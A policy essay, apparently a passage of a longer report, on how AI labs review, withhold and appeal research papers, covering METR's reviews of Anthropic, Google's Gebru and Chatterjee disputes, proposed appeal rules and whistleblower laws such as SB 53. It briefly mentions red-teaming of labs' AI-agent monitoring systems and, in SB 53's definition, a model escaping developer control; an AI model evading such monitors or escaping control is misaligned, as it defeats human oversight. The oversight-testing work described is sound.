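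The terms of these reviews changed too. For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they had changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a draft even if the company never uses it. The terms disclosed in November were better because, although Anthropic could remove non-public information, METR could reveal that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed.

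*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Gyges thought METR staff would probably have to recuse themselves if they were held to the rules for accountants.

Those are good objections on recusal and removal, but METR does better on pay. It took no money from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. METR's *Updates* page records around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so METR would still have work if one of them shut it out.

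A lab could commission the same service for its papers. For the hypothetical lab that withholds 40 papers or passages a year, getting METR's four judgements on all of them would take a reviewer about 240 hours, at six hours each.

### The case for reviewers who work close by

Reviewers who work alongside researchers hear about a project before there is a draft. They know which results surprised people and which colleague to ask about an unusual number. Authors may also listen more readily to someone they know. Google made a similar argument when it moved responsible AI teams into DeepMind in 2024, promising clearer accountability and a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users".

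The evidence suggests that internal reviewers are faster than external ones. METR's 2025 review took ten weeks, and its review of the February 2026 sabotage report came out about four weeks after the version it examined. Authors facing a conference deadline could not wait that long. Google's Responsible Innovation team, by contrast, was finishing about ten reviews a week. Risk reports are longer than most papers, so the gap would be smaller for papers but probably would not disappear.

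The evidence is mixed on whether outsiders can learn enough to review a lab's work. In 2025 METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but could interview only one. It also couldn't verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. Outsiders have found more when they had better access. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. METR reported previously unknown weaknesses at both companies.

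Companies sometimes listen to outsiders. A draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Anthropic may have been more willing to make changes because it knew METR would publish its opinion.

None of this evidence compares near and distant reviewers on the same papers. A lab could do that by having both kinds of reviewer independently assess the same 50 papers, then asking a third party to examine the cases where their verdicts differed.

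Reviewers can also work near researchers without depending on them for money. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic without drawing a salary from it. A lab could seat its hazard reviewer among the researchers and let a board committee set that person's pay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedding outside evaluators, but those supervisors have government backing, which METR lacks. Daily contact can turn reviewers and authors into friends, so the lab should move reviewers to a different research group every couple of years.

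### Scoring Google DeepMind's council

The checklist proposed here gives each part of independence up to two points. The auditor counts only what a document shows and gives a range of scores where documents are missing, because an unpublished rule may still exist. The last two columns apply the checklist to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, using only what Google and the lab have published, so press reports about the 2026 reorganisation don't count.

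| Part | One point | Two points | Published about the council | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Reviewers and their manager run no product, research or policy team | Reviewers answer to the board | Members are senior leaders from the lab's different teams | 0 |
| Pay and promotion | Managers of those teams give feedback but don't decide | Those managers have no part in it | Nothing | 0–2 |
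| Access to the work | Reviewers see what staff send them | They can demand any draft, data or interview | Staff present assessments and test results | 1–2 |
| Power to stop a paper | The decider must answer their advice in writing | They can stop a paper on hazard grounds | The council makes recommendations | 0–1 |
| Protection from removal | Members have fixed terms | Only the board can remove them or abolish the body | Membership rotates, on unstated terms | 0–2 |
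| Recusal | A written rule exists | Minutes also show that members follow it | Nothing | 0–2 |

The council scores somewhere between 1 and 9 points out of 12. An auditor should publish all six scores as well as the total, because a body can do well overall and still be unable to stop a paper, as DeepMind's health panel was. Most of the uncertainty comes from missing documents that would be short and easy to produce. If Google DeepMind published the council's recusal record and its members' terms of appointment, the range of possible totals would shrink from eight points to four.

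## Appealing a blocked paper inside the company

An appeal is a request for someone other than whoever made the decision to reconsider a refusal, a delay or a required change. As of December 2026, no leading AI lab appears to have published a right of appeal for its authors. This is weak evidence that no lab has one, because labs publish little about how they review papers and the rule could be in an employee handbook. But if authors have to ask whether they can appeal, they will often have to ask the person who just refused the paper.

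Other organisations that handle papers do publish appeal rights. In 2026 arXiv, the website where many AI researchers post papers before peer review, announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI-written material. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence and the author can appeal. Google apparently publishes no right of appeal for researchers whose papers it refuses, even if the papers are sound.

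Two disputes at Google provide the best evidence of how authors fare without a published right of appeal. Jeff Dean, who then ran the research division, had a stake in both. He helped make the decision Timnit Gebru wanted to contest, and he had co-written the paper Satrajit Chatterjee wanted to criticise.

### The order to withdraw a paper on language models

Gebru's paper collected existing research and reported no new experiments. The authors submitted it to a conference in October 2020. According to a press account quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, Dean knew about the paper early on because Gebru mentioned it in her reply to the glowing annual review he had written her that month.

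The two sides disagree about how much notice Google had. Dean wrote that the authors shared the paper only a day before the deadline, then submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' feedback. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff in advance, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. Both could be right, because Gebru could have told the policy staff that a paper was coming without sending them a draft. Dean also wrote that the paper "was approved for submission", but he didn't say who approved it or whether that person had the authority to do so. Google's approval records could presumably have answered both questions.

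In November, Gebru was ordered to withdraw the paper. In the email that Platformer printed, she described getting a calendar invitation at about 2 pm for a meeting at 4:30, with no explanation. At the meeting, she learned that she had to retract the paper by 27 November, a date unrelated to the conference's schedule and in a week when most people would be away. Gebru said that she could instead take her name off the paper.

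She asked what the specific objections were, who had made them and what she could change. Eventually she learned that her manager could read her a "privileged and confidential" document, but she was not allowed to know who had written it or what process they had followed. She wrote a detailed response to the objections she could piece together. By her account, nobody answered it, and the company repeated the order.

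Dean said that a team from several departments reviewed the paper and that the authors were told why it fell short. For example, he said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research on making them more efficient, and discussed bias but not recent work on reducing it. If those were the main problems, a few paragraphs and citations would have fixed them, and Gebru wrote that she was already planning revisions. Removing the Google authors' names would have fixed nothing in the paper, so it makes sense only if the company was mainly worried about what appeared under its name.

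Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru and members of her former team disputed Dean's judgement of the paper. Julien Cornebise of University College London, who had seen a draft, called it "very solid and well-researched", according to Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020). Language Log quoted an account in which another academic found it "middle of the road". These remarks don't address the omissions Dean named, but they suggest it was an ordinary paper that peer reviewers could have judged.

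Gebru then sent the company a list of conditions. Dean wrote that she demanded the exact feedback and the identity of everyone he and Megan Kacholia had consulted, and that she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. Data Center Dynamics reported Gebru's account, in which she refused to retract the paper without further discussion and said she would otherwise resign after an appropriate amount of time. She described this as a request to negotiate (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Google replied that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her access to its systems. It also reportedly objected to an email in which she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. Whether she resigned depends largely on whether her offer to leave later counts as a resignation.

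More than 2,200 employees signed a letter asking Google's senior leaders to explain how and why they had "unilaterally rejected" the paper. The conference still published it in March 2021.

Someone outside the research division would have had to decide an appeal, because Dean ran the division. Gebru would also have needed the objections in writing, since nobody can answer feedback they haven't read. Her demand for the feedback was therefore an ordinary part of an appeal, though her demand for the advisers' names is harder to judge. The new decider could have ordered the authors to add the missing research before the conference's final deadline. Google would also have had to wait for the result before treating her ultimatum as a resignation.

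In 2021, Google announced a more transparent research review, which might have spared Gebru hearing the objections read aloud. But the announcement didn't promise authors written comments or a hearing by anyone outside the research division. Chatterjee asked to publish his paper in November 2021, so his case gives some idea of how the updated process worked.

### The paper that disputed Google's chip designs

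In June 2021, *Nature* published a paper by Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini, Dean and other Google researchers on an AI method, later named AlphaChip, for deciding where to place the large components of a computer chip. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager whose team had been assessing whether Google could sell the method.

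Chatterjee gives his account in a sworn court document, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). Soon after the *Nature* paper came out, he, three Google colleagues and some outside scientists began a paper comparing its method with older ones. They reported that RePlAce, an academic tool, produced layouts with 26% better wire length using 100,000 times less computation, and that simulated annealing, a classical search technique, did better in six hours than Google's method did in six hours after 48 hours of training.

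The team asked for permission to publish on 1 November 2021. Jay Yagnik, a vice-president who reported to Dean, set up a special committee to decide. Its chair, Jon Orwant, also reported up to Dean. Chatterjee complained that month that the committee wasn't independent, and says Yagnik refused to set up an independent one. On 23 March 2022, 20 weeks after the request, the committee told him it had rejected the paper.

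In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) call the same committee "independent" and date its decision to February. They quote Orwant's declaration to the court that the draft's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They write that another Google team had reproduced the *Nature* results, and that they themselves gave the committee short scripts that made their method perform much better than it had in Chatterjee's draft, well enough to beat simulated annealing.

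If that is right, the committee had a good reason to hold the paper. Chatterjee's team may have set up AlphaChip badly, which is what he accused the AlphaChip team of doing with commercial tools. But neither side's account mentions whether his team had a chance to run the scripts and reply. An email he sent in February suggests the committee wanted more experiments before publication. He also alleges that the *Nature* paper never went through PubApprove, the company's usual approval system, and Goldie and colleagues don't address this. If he is right, Google reviewed the criticism more strictly than the original claim.

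Google had already disciplined Chatterjee over how he criticised the research. In April 2021 it gave him a written warning for, among other things, "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". It also lowered his performance rating and made him ineligible for promotion in that year's cycle. A Google investigator later declared under oath that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud. Chatterjee denies saying this.

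In June 2021 he wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to have Dean step aside from the dispute. The committee said in March 2022 that it would not examine the conduct of the *Nature* authors and sent him to Employee Relations, part of human resources. When the committee refused his paper, he said that he would take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet. Google fired him that month, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). (His complaint gives the date as 23 May, but he had already sued by then.)

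Google told the court that Chatterjee's lawsuit was "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively let the case proceed, pointing out that an internal personnel matter can also involve a report of unlawful conduct. The two sides settled in May 2024, so no court decided who was right. The lawsuit could not have served as an appeal, because Chatterjee was suing over his treatment as an employee, and his complaint expressly says that this does not include the refusal to publish.

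The scientific argument continued after Chatterjee left. Somebody leaked a draft of his paper, and he says he doesn't know who. In September 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the Google paper saying that it was investigating. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor told them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting", and the journal published an addendum that September. They also report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chips and 25 in a later one. This shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that older methods would have done worse.

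Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had meanwhile tested the method. Goldie and colleagues objected that the first test skipped the method's preliminary training, used far less computing power and relied on outdated chip designs. The San Diego team's revised study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, started from the trained version that Google had released in August 2024 and included a modern design with 532 large components. Simulated annealing still did better on that design, in a fraction of the time and with fewer computing resources. This supports Chatterjee's main point about annealing, but it doesn't show that the experiments in his own draft were sound, which the committee had to judge.

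An appeal would have needed a reviewer who didn't report to Dean, which ruled out the whole research division. A chip-design specialist from outside Google could have run both teams' code with the same computing budget. The comparison with RePlAce used public test designs, so the specialist could have checked that part without seeing any of Google's secrets. If only that part held up, the authors could have published it alone, perhaps alongside a reply from the *Nature* authors. Separate investigators should have handled the accusation of fraud, because authors shouldn't have to prove that their colleagues are dishonest to publish a result that contradicts them.

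### Rules for an appeal

The proposed design adds an appeal to the forms and hazard panel described in earlier sections. Any author employed by the lab can appeal without a manager's consent. They can contest a refusal, an ordered change, an embargo, a missed deadline, or an order to withdraw a paper or remove names from it. They can also appeal if someone outside the research team stops a study before there is a draft.

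The original decider has five working days to send written reasons, which the author may keep. The author then has ten working days to reply in two pages, naming the mistake and the remedy they want. The new decider then has 15 working days to rule. The appeal takes six weeks at most, whereas Chatterjee waited 20 weeks for a first answer.

Google gave a scientific reason for its refusal in both disputes. None of the forms proposed earlier covers such a reason, so the table includes scientific quality as a separate ground.

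| Ground | First decider | Who hears the appeal | If the appeal runs late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The hazard panel, or a chief executive who stops a paper the panel has approved | Three new people, at least two from outside the lab | Deputies take over, and the paper stays on hold |
| Commercial | The head of research | A board member with no role in research or products | The embargo ends on its original date |
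| Legal | The general counsel | A law firm that didn't advise on the refusal | The authors may publish everything except the disputed passage |
| Scientific quality | The research lead | A specialist from outside the lab | The authors may submit the paper for peer review |
| Other reputational | The research lead | The head of research | The authors may publish |

Whoever decides the appeal must not have taken part in the original decision and must not report to anyone who did. They also must not have helped write the paper or any paper it criticises. If the head of research helped write one of these papers, the appeal goes to someone outside the research division.

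The author may dispute any reason on the form and bring new evidence. The company may not add reasons during the appeal unless it discovers a hazard. Without this limit, the company could answer each rebuttal with another objection and prolong the appeal indefinitely.

An appeal also needs remedies between full release and refusal. The new decider could:

- remove a passage, or show it only to vetted readers;
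- narrow a claim to what the experiments support;
- require the authors to discuss research they left out;
- shorten an embargo;
- let the authors publish without the company's name, if they agree.

If the paper stays on hold, the lab should deposit a dated copy with an independent archive or notary so the authors can later prove when they got the result.

### Rehearing the paper or only checking the process

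A lab can let whoever hears the appeal reconsider the whole paper, or only check whether the first decision was made fairly. A fairness check covers matters such as whether the reviewers had the right expertise, whether any of them had a conflict of interest, and whether anyone read the author's reply. It doesn't settle whether the paper should be published. If the check reveals a serious fault, a new panel reviews the paper from the start.

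A reviewer checking only the process would probably have faulted Google for how it gave Gebru its reasons, and might have faulted her for giving too little notice. But Google could then have put the same objections in writing and refused the paper again. In a full rehearing, the reviewer would have had to consider whether the missing research justified withdrawing the paper. In Chatterjee's case, a reviewer could have quickly found the committee's reporting line on an organisation chart, but would have needed a rehearing with both teams' code to judge whether the committee was right.

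A full rehearing is therefore better for quality, commercial and reputational objections. It takes longer, but if the new decider wrongly releases a paper, the harm is usually limited to a week of embarrassment or a lost trade secret.

Hazard refusals are different because appeals would release far more hazardous papers than harmless ones. At the illustrative lab, about 8 hazardous papers and 5 harmless ones reach the hazard panel each year, and the panel refuses about 6.4 of the hazardous papers and 0.14 of the harmless ones. If every refused author appealed and an equally accurate new panel judged each paper afresh, it would release about 1.4 more hazardous papers and 0.13 more harmless ones a year, or roughly ten hazardous papers for every harmless one.

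Real authors would be choosier, since those with harmless papers have more reason to appeal. But the trade would be even only if authors of hazardous papers appealed about a tenth as often as the others. Even then, one wrongly released pathogen paper could do far more harm than one wrongly withheld paper. (As before, the numbers assume that the two panels make unrelated mistakes.)

When a lab blocks a paper as hazardous, the appeal panel should check whether the reviewers followed the process and let the author reopen specific questions of fact. The author might show that the dangerous passage is already in a textbook, that a manufacturer has fixed the flaw, or that the paper still works without the passage. The panel can answer these questions without voting again on the whole paper.

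### Delay, leaks and pressure

An appeal needn't slow an urgent decision to hold back something dangerous, because the paper stays on hold until the appeal ends. Managers' objections to delay are stronger when publication itself is urgent, for example when criminals are already using the flaw that a paper describes. In that case, the lab should already have warned whoever can fix the flaw, and should decide the appeal within three working days. If a conference deadline is close and nobody has raised a hazard, the authors can submit the paper on time and withdraw it if they lose the appeal.

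Appeals can also spread hazardous content to more people. With the 1% chance of a leak per reader assumed earlier, adding three readers to the first three raises the total risk from about 3% to 6%. This is another reason to prefer process checks for hazards. Most of the evidence for these checks is in the forms, the conflict declarations and the correspondence, so the appeal panel can often rule without reading the dangerous passage. If a question of fact depends on the passage, one specialist can read it.

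The most difficult objection to appeals is that they put pressure on reviewers. An adviser may be less frank about a famous colleague's paper if the colleague will find out who advised on it. Google may have had a fair reason to refuse when Gebru asked for the advisers' names, but an author who knows nothing about the advisers can't point out that one of them is a rival. As a compromise, the lab could name whoever made the decision, describe each adviser's expertise and reporting line, and have someone outside the research division check for conflicts of interest. Authors should send their arguments to a clerk so that they can't lobby the panel in private.

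Authors come under pressure too. Chatterjee alleges that one of his co-authors was denied promotion in April 2022 after spending "considerable time" on the disputed paper despite guidance to focus elsewhere. The co-author's manager had co-written the *Nature* paper. No court has tested the allegation. A lab can avoid the problem by barring managers from rating an author during an appeal over a paper that challenges the manager's own work, and for a year afterwards. The lab should still be able to discipline someone who knowingly makes a false accusation during an appeal, but not someone for losing one.

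## Dissenting outside the review chain

An author who loses an appeal, or has nowhere to appeal, can still take their name off the paper, use a company hotline, go to the board, tell a regulator, or resign and speak out. Companies and legislators designed most of these channels for reports of danger or lawbreaking, so the channels are of little use to an author whose only complaint is that a good paper will never be published.

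### Removing a name, or leaving

An author's mildest protest is to take their name off the paper. This suits an author whose company has ordered changes that make the paper misleading, because they no longer have to vouch for it. It also breaks no confidentiality agreement. But the author loses the credit, and readers won't know that anyone objected. Removing a name doesn't help get a paper published if the company has refused it outright, unless the company is mainly worried about its own name appearing on the paper, as Google may have been with Gebru's.

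Resigning makes it easier to criticise the company, but usually not to publish the paper. The company normally owns the draft, the data and the code, and the author's duty of confidentiality continues after they leave. OpenAI (2026) wrote that revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited under confidentiality agreements for current and former employees", apart from disclosures that the law protects. A former employee may be able to repeat a study with public models and data, unless the original tested an unreleased model.

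An author who publishes a secret method from memory risks a lawsuit. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act makes an exception for people who give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but the exception doesn't cover sending a paper to a journal.

Researchers who only want to give their opinion have more freedom. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two research leaders who were staying at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of his warning. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Nolan does not report that any of the three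 released a withheld result, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat someone who posted a refused paper.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the open letter

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox described an OpenAI exit agreement that barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned (quoted in Willison, 2024).

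*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. Sam Altman responded to Piper's report by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. But the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because someone who saw a 10% chance of losing $2 million faced an expected cost of $200,000 for speaking out.

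Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had promised former staff it would not cancel their vested equity and had released most of them from non-disparagement terms. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns.

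In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such reports. The SEC has not disclosed any action on the complaint.

On 4 June 2024, between those two events, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

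- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

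The fourth principle comes closest to a right to publish a paper the lab has refused. It would cover a paper on a dangerous model, but not one on a weakness in Google Translate. The signatories accepted that once an adequate confidential process existed, staff should try it first.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the public charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That's plausible, but the charges would also lack detail if the whistleblowers had nothing more to reveal.

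### Hotlines and boards

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, and that October it published its policy for raising concerns. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Someone who reports misconduct should normally get an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then leave the decision alone or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

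That resembles the process check proposed earlier for hazard appeals, but the policy describes it as a way of getting input, not a formal investigation, and sets no deadline. The policy also gives the compliance team no power to release a paper. An author could use it to tell the board that a model is dangerous, but probably not to complain that the company refused a paper about jobs. Staff may go to outside authorities without warning OpenAI first, but the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct.

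Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public at the time, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's behaviour. But the officer also helps make the final decision on the company's risk reports, so a researcher who thinks a risk report misstates the evidence might have to complain to someone who helped approve it.

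By July 2026, Anthropic had described two other channels, one for emergencies and one for suggesting safety improvements. Its summary does not cover refused papers. When Anthropic published its policy, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published only fragments of theirs or nothing at all.

Using an internal channel has risks even if the policy forbids retaliation. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers reported internally first, as did 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two percentages describe different populations. If they described the same one, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the others, but the true ratio could be very different. Internal reporting still plausibly raises the risk, because a company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

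An author can also write to the board directly, but the directors will probably ask managers for their account, which makes it hard to stay anonymous. California now requires the largest developers to share certain anonymous reports with their directors every quarter, so an employee who files such a report doesn't have to contact the board directly.

### Whom the laws protect

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report certain dangers, even if nobody has broken a law. The state's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report legal violations, including violations of SB 53.

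| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees of developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law's transparency rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | In force |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers and some colleagues | In force |
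| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Due to cover AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related violations of federal law, security lapses and neglected dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Apparently still a bill |

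Only very large dangers count under SB 53. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
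- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. According to the text on FindLaw, they must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses each quarter, except where a report accuses one of them.

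LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. The law leaves out contractors, who often test models for dangers. It also doesn't make clear whether "covered employee" means a small safety team or also everyone in information security. An employee can use the anonymous channel in good faith, but is protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" the report. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating. A lawsuit by the employee is a better deterrent, since a court can award damages and block a dismissal while the case continues.

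People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Protection against retaliation may start later in some member states. It also depends on a contract under EU law, as AIWI explains. Researchers with British contracts at Google DeepMind's London headquarters would therefore probably have to rely on Britain's whistleblowing law.

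The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people and smaller dangers than SB 53. It would protect someone who reports a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and it would set no minimum number of deaths. Winning claimants would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and companies could not use contracts to take these rights away.

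Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action after its referral to a committee that day. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate then failed, by 50 votes to 46, to bring that bill to the floor. In September, POGO (2026), a government watchdog, thought negotiators might proceed with only the House bill and the Senate committee's version. This probably hurt the amendment's chances, although negotiators could still add it.

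A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. But it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override could cover parts of SB 53.

### Reporting a danger without publishing the paper

Suppose a safety researcher at a large Californian lab writes a paper with three findings. An unreleased model gave amateurs expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company's public safety report claimed the model could not do this. The model also gave women less ambitious career advice than men. The lab refuses to publish the paper.

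A researcher who is a covered employee can report the weapon finding to the attorney general, but LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The false safety claim is a better basis for a report because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe the claim was false could report it, and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The career finding fits neither category, so SB 53 would not protect a researcher who reported it, even though the finding might matter to millions of users.

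SB 53's whistleblower provisions don't make the company release the research, though the attorney general may receive the data and the company may have to correct its safety report. The proposed federal law wouldn't get the paper published either, because journals and the public are not among its permitted recipients of disclosures.

Posting the paper online could also weaken the researcher's protection for the original report. Under SB 53, an employee who sues must first show that the protected report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons, and an unauthorised posting could be one.

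EU law gives more protection to public disclosure. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the law may protect it if the authorities or the company failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A researcher could perhaps tell a newspaper about the weapon finding on one of these grounds. The career finding would qualify only if it revealed a breach of EU law, and wanting to publish is not one of the grounds.

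### When a lab approves a paper it should have stopped

An author or colleague may instead think that the lab has approved something dangerous, in which case they have to act before the paper comes out. An author wouldn't stop publication by removing their name. Refusing to consent to submission might stop it, since journals generally require every author's agreement, but the company could drop the objector from the author list.

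The legal channels are poorly suited to reporting a dangerous paper. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what an AI model does, so its provision on catastrophic risk probably wouldn't protect someone who reported a paper containing a pathogen recipe that scientists worked out without a model. Someone who reported a paper on how to remove a model's safeguards would have a better chance of protection. The definition also excludes information from a model if the public can already get it elsewhere in similar form, so once the recipe is published, a model that repeats it could fall outside the definition.

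If a company hotline can respond before release, it is a better choice than a regulator, but OpenAI's policy doesn't pause a launch while the compliance team considers a safety concern. Going to the press would be worse than either, because a public warning about a dangerous passage would direct readers to it.

The hazard rule proposed earlier gives the chief executive five working days to stop an approved paper. In that time, a lab could let anyone who has read the paper file a one-page dissent naming the passage and the harm they expect. A specialist new to the paper would read it and advise the chief executive before the five days ran out. A dissent would guarantee this second look but would not block the paper by itself, since that would give every reader a veto.

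In the illustrative lab, the panel approves about 6.5 papers a year. About 1.75 of these, more than a quarter, are hazardous, so a dissenter would often be right. Even if somebody objected to every approved paper, the specialist would need only about 39 hours a year to review them. With the 90% accuracy assumed before, the specialist would identify about 1.6 of the hazardous papers and wrongly object to about 0.5 of the harmless ones. The lab should choose a specialist whose background differs from the panel's.

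The dissenter may also think an approved paper is wrong rather than dangerous, as Chatterjee believed about Google's chip design paper. That is less urgent, because a journal can correct a bad comparison after publication.

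## How the US government reviews its employees' writings and hears appeals

The US government has reviewed its employees' writings for much longer than any AI lab has. Many of its rules are public, and it has fought authors over them in court for more than fifty years. Current and former staff who have agreed to prepublication review submit their writings to officials, who remove classified information. The CIA has required secrecy agreements since its founding in 1947. Every US intelligence agency now requires at least some former employees to submit their writings for review for the rest of their lives, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019) that five former officials filed against the government.

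### From the secrecy agreement to the courtroom

An employee signs a secrecy agreement before seeing any secrets. Standard Form 312 covers classified information in general. Form 4414 covers "sensitive compartmented information", which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. Its signers agree to submit for review any writing that might derive from this information, even a novel. Both agreements last for life. The CIA also has its own agreement. According to a CIA document cited in the complaint, the agency won't give authors a copy of the agreement they signed, although such agreements usually aren't classified.

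An author who writes about intelligence work sends the draft to the agency before showing it to anyone without the right clearance. Under the current rules, that includes editors, co-authors, peer reviewers and the author's own lawyer.

The agency's reviewers look for classified information and may refer the draft to other agencies whose secrets it might contain. Timothy Edgar, a former civil liberties official, wrote a book on surveillance that went to the CIA and the National Security Agency. He couldn't communicate directly with the reviewers at either agency, according to the five officials' allegations, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland summarised in *Edgar v. Coats*.

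The agency then clears the draft, asks the author to reword passages or orders redactions. The redactions sometimes cover facts that newspapers have already published, which authors find especially maddening. The courts have accepted the government's argument that a former official can confirm a leak by repeating it, because readers give more weight to a former official's word. AI labs have the same problem. Rivals learn little from a journalist's guess at the size of Google's newest model until a Google researcher publishes the same number, which confirms the guess.

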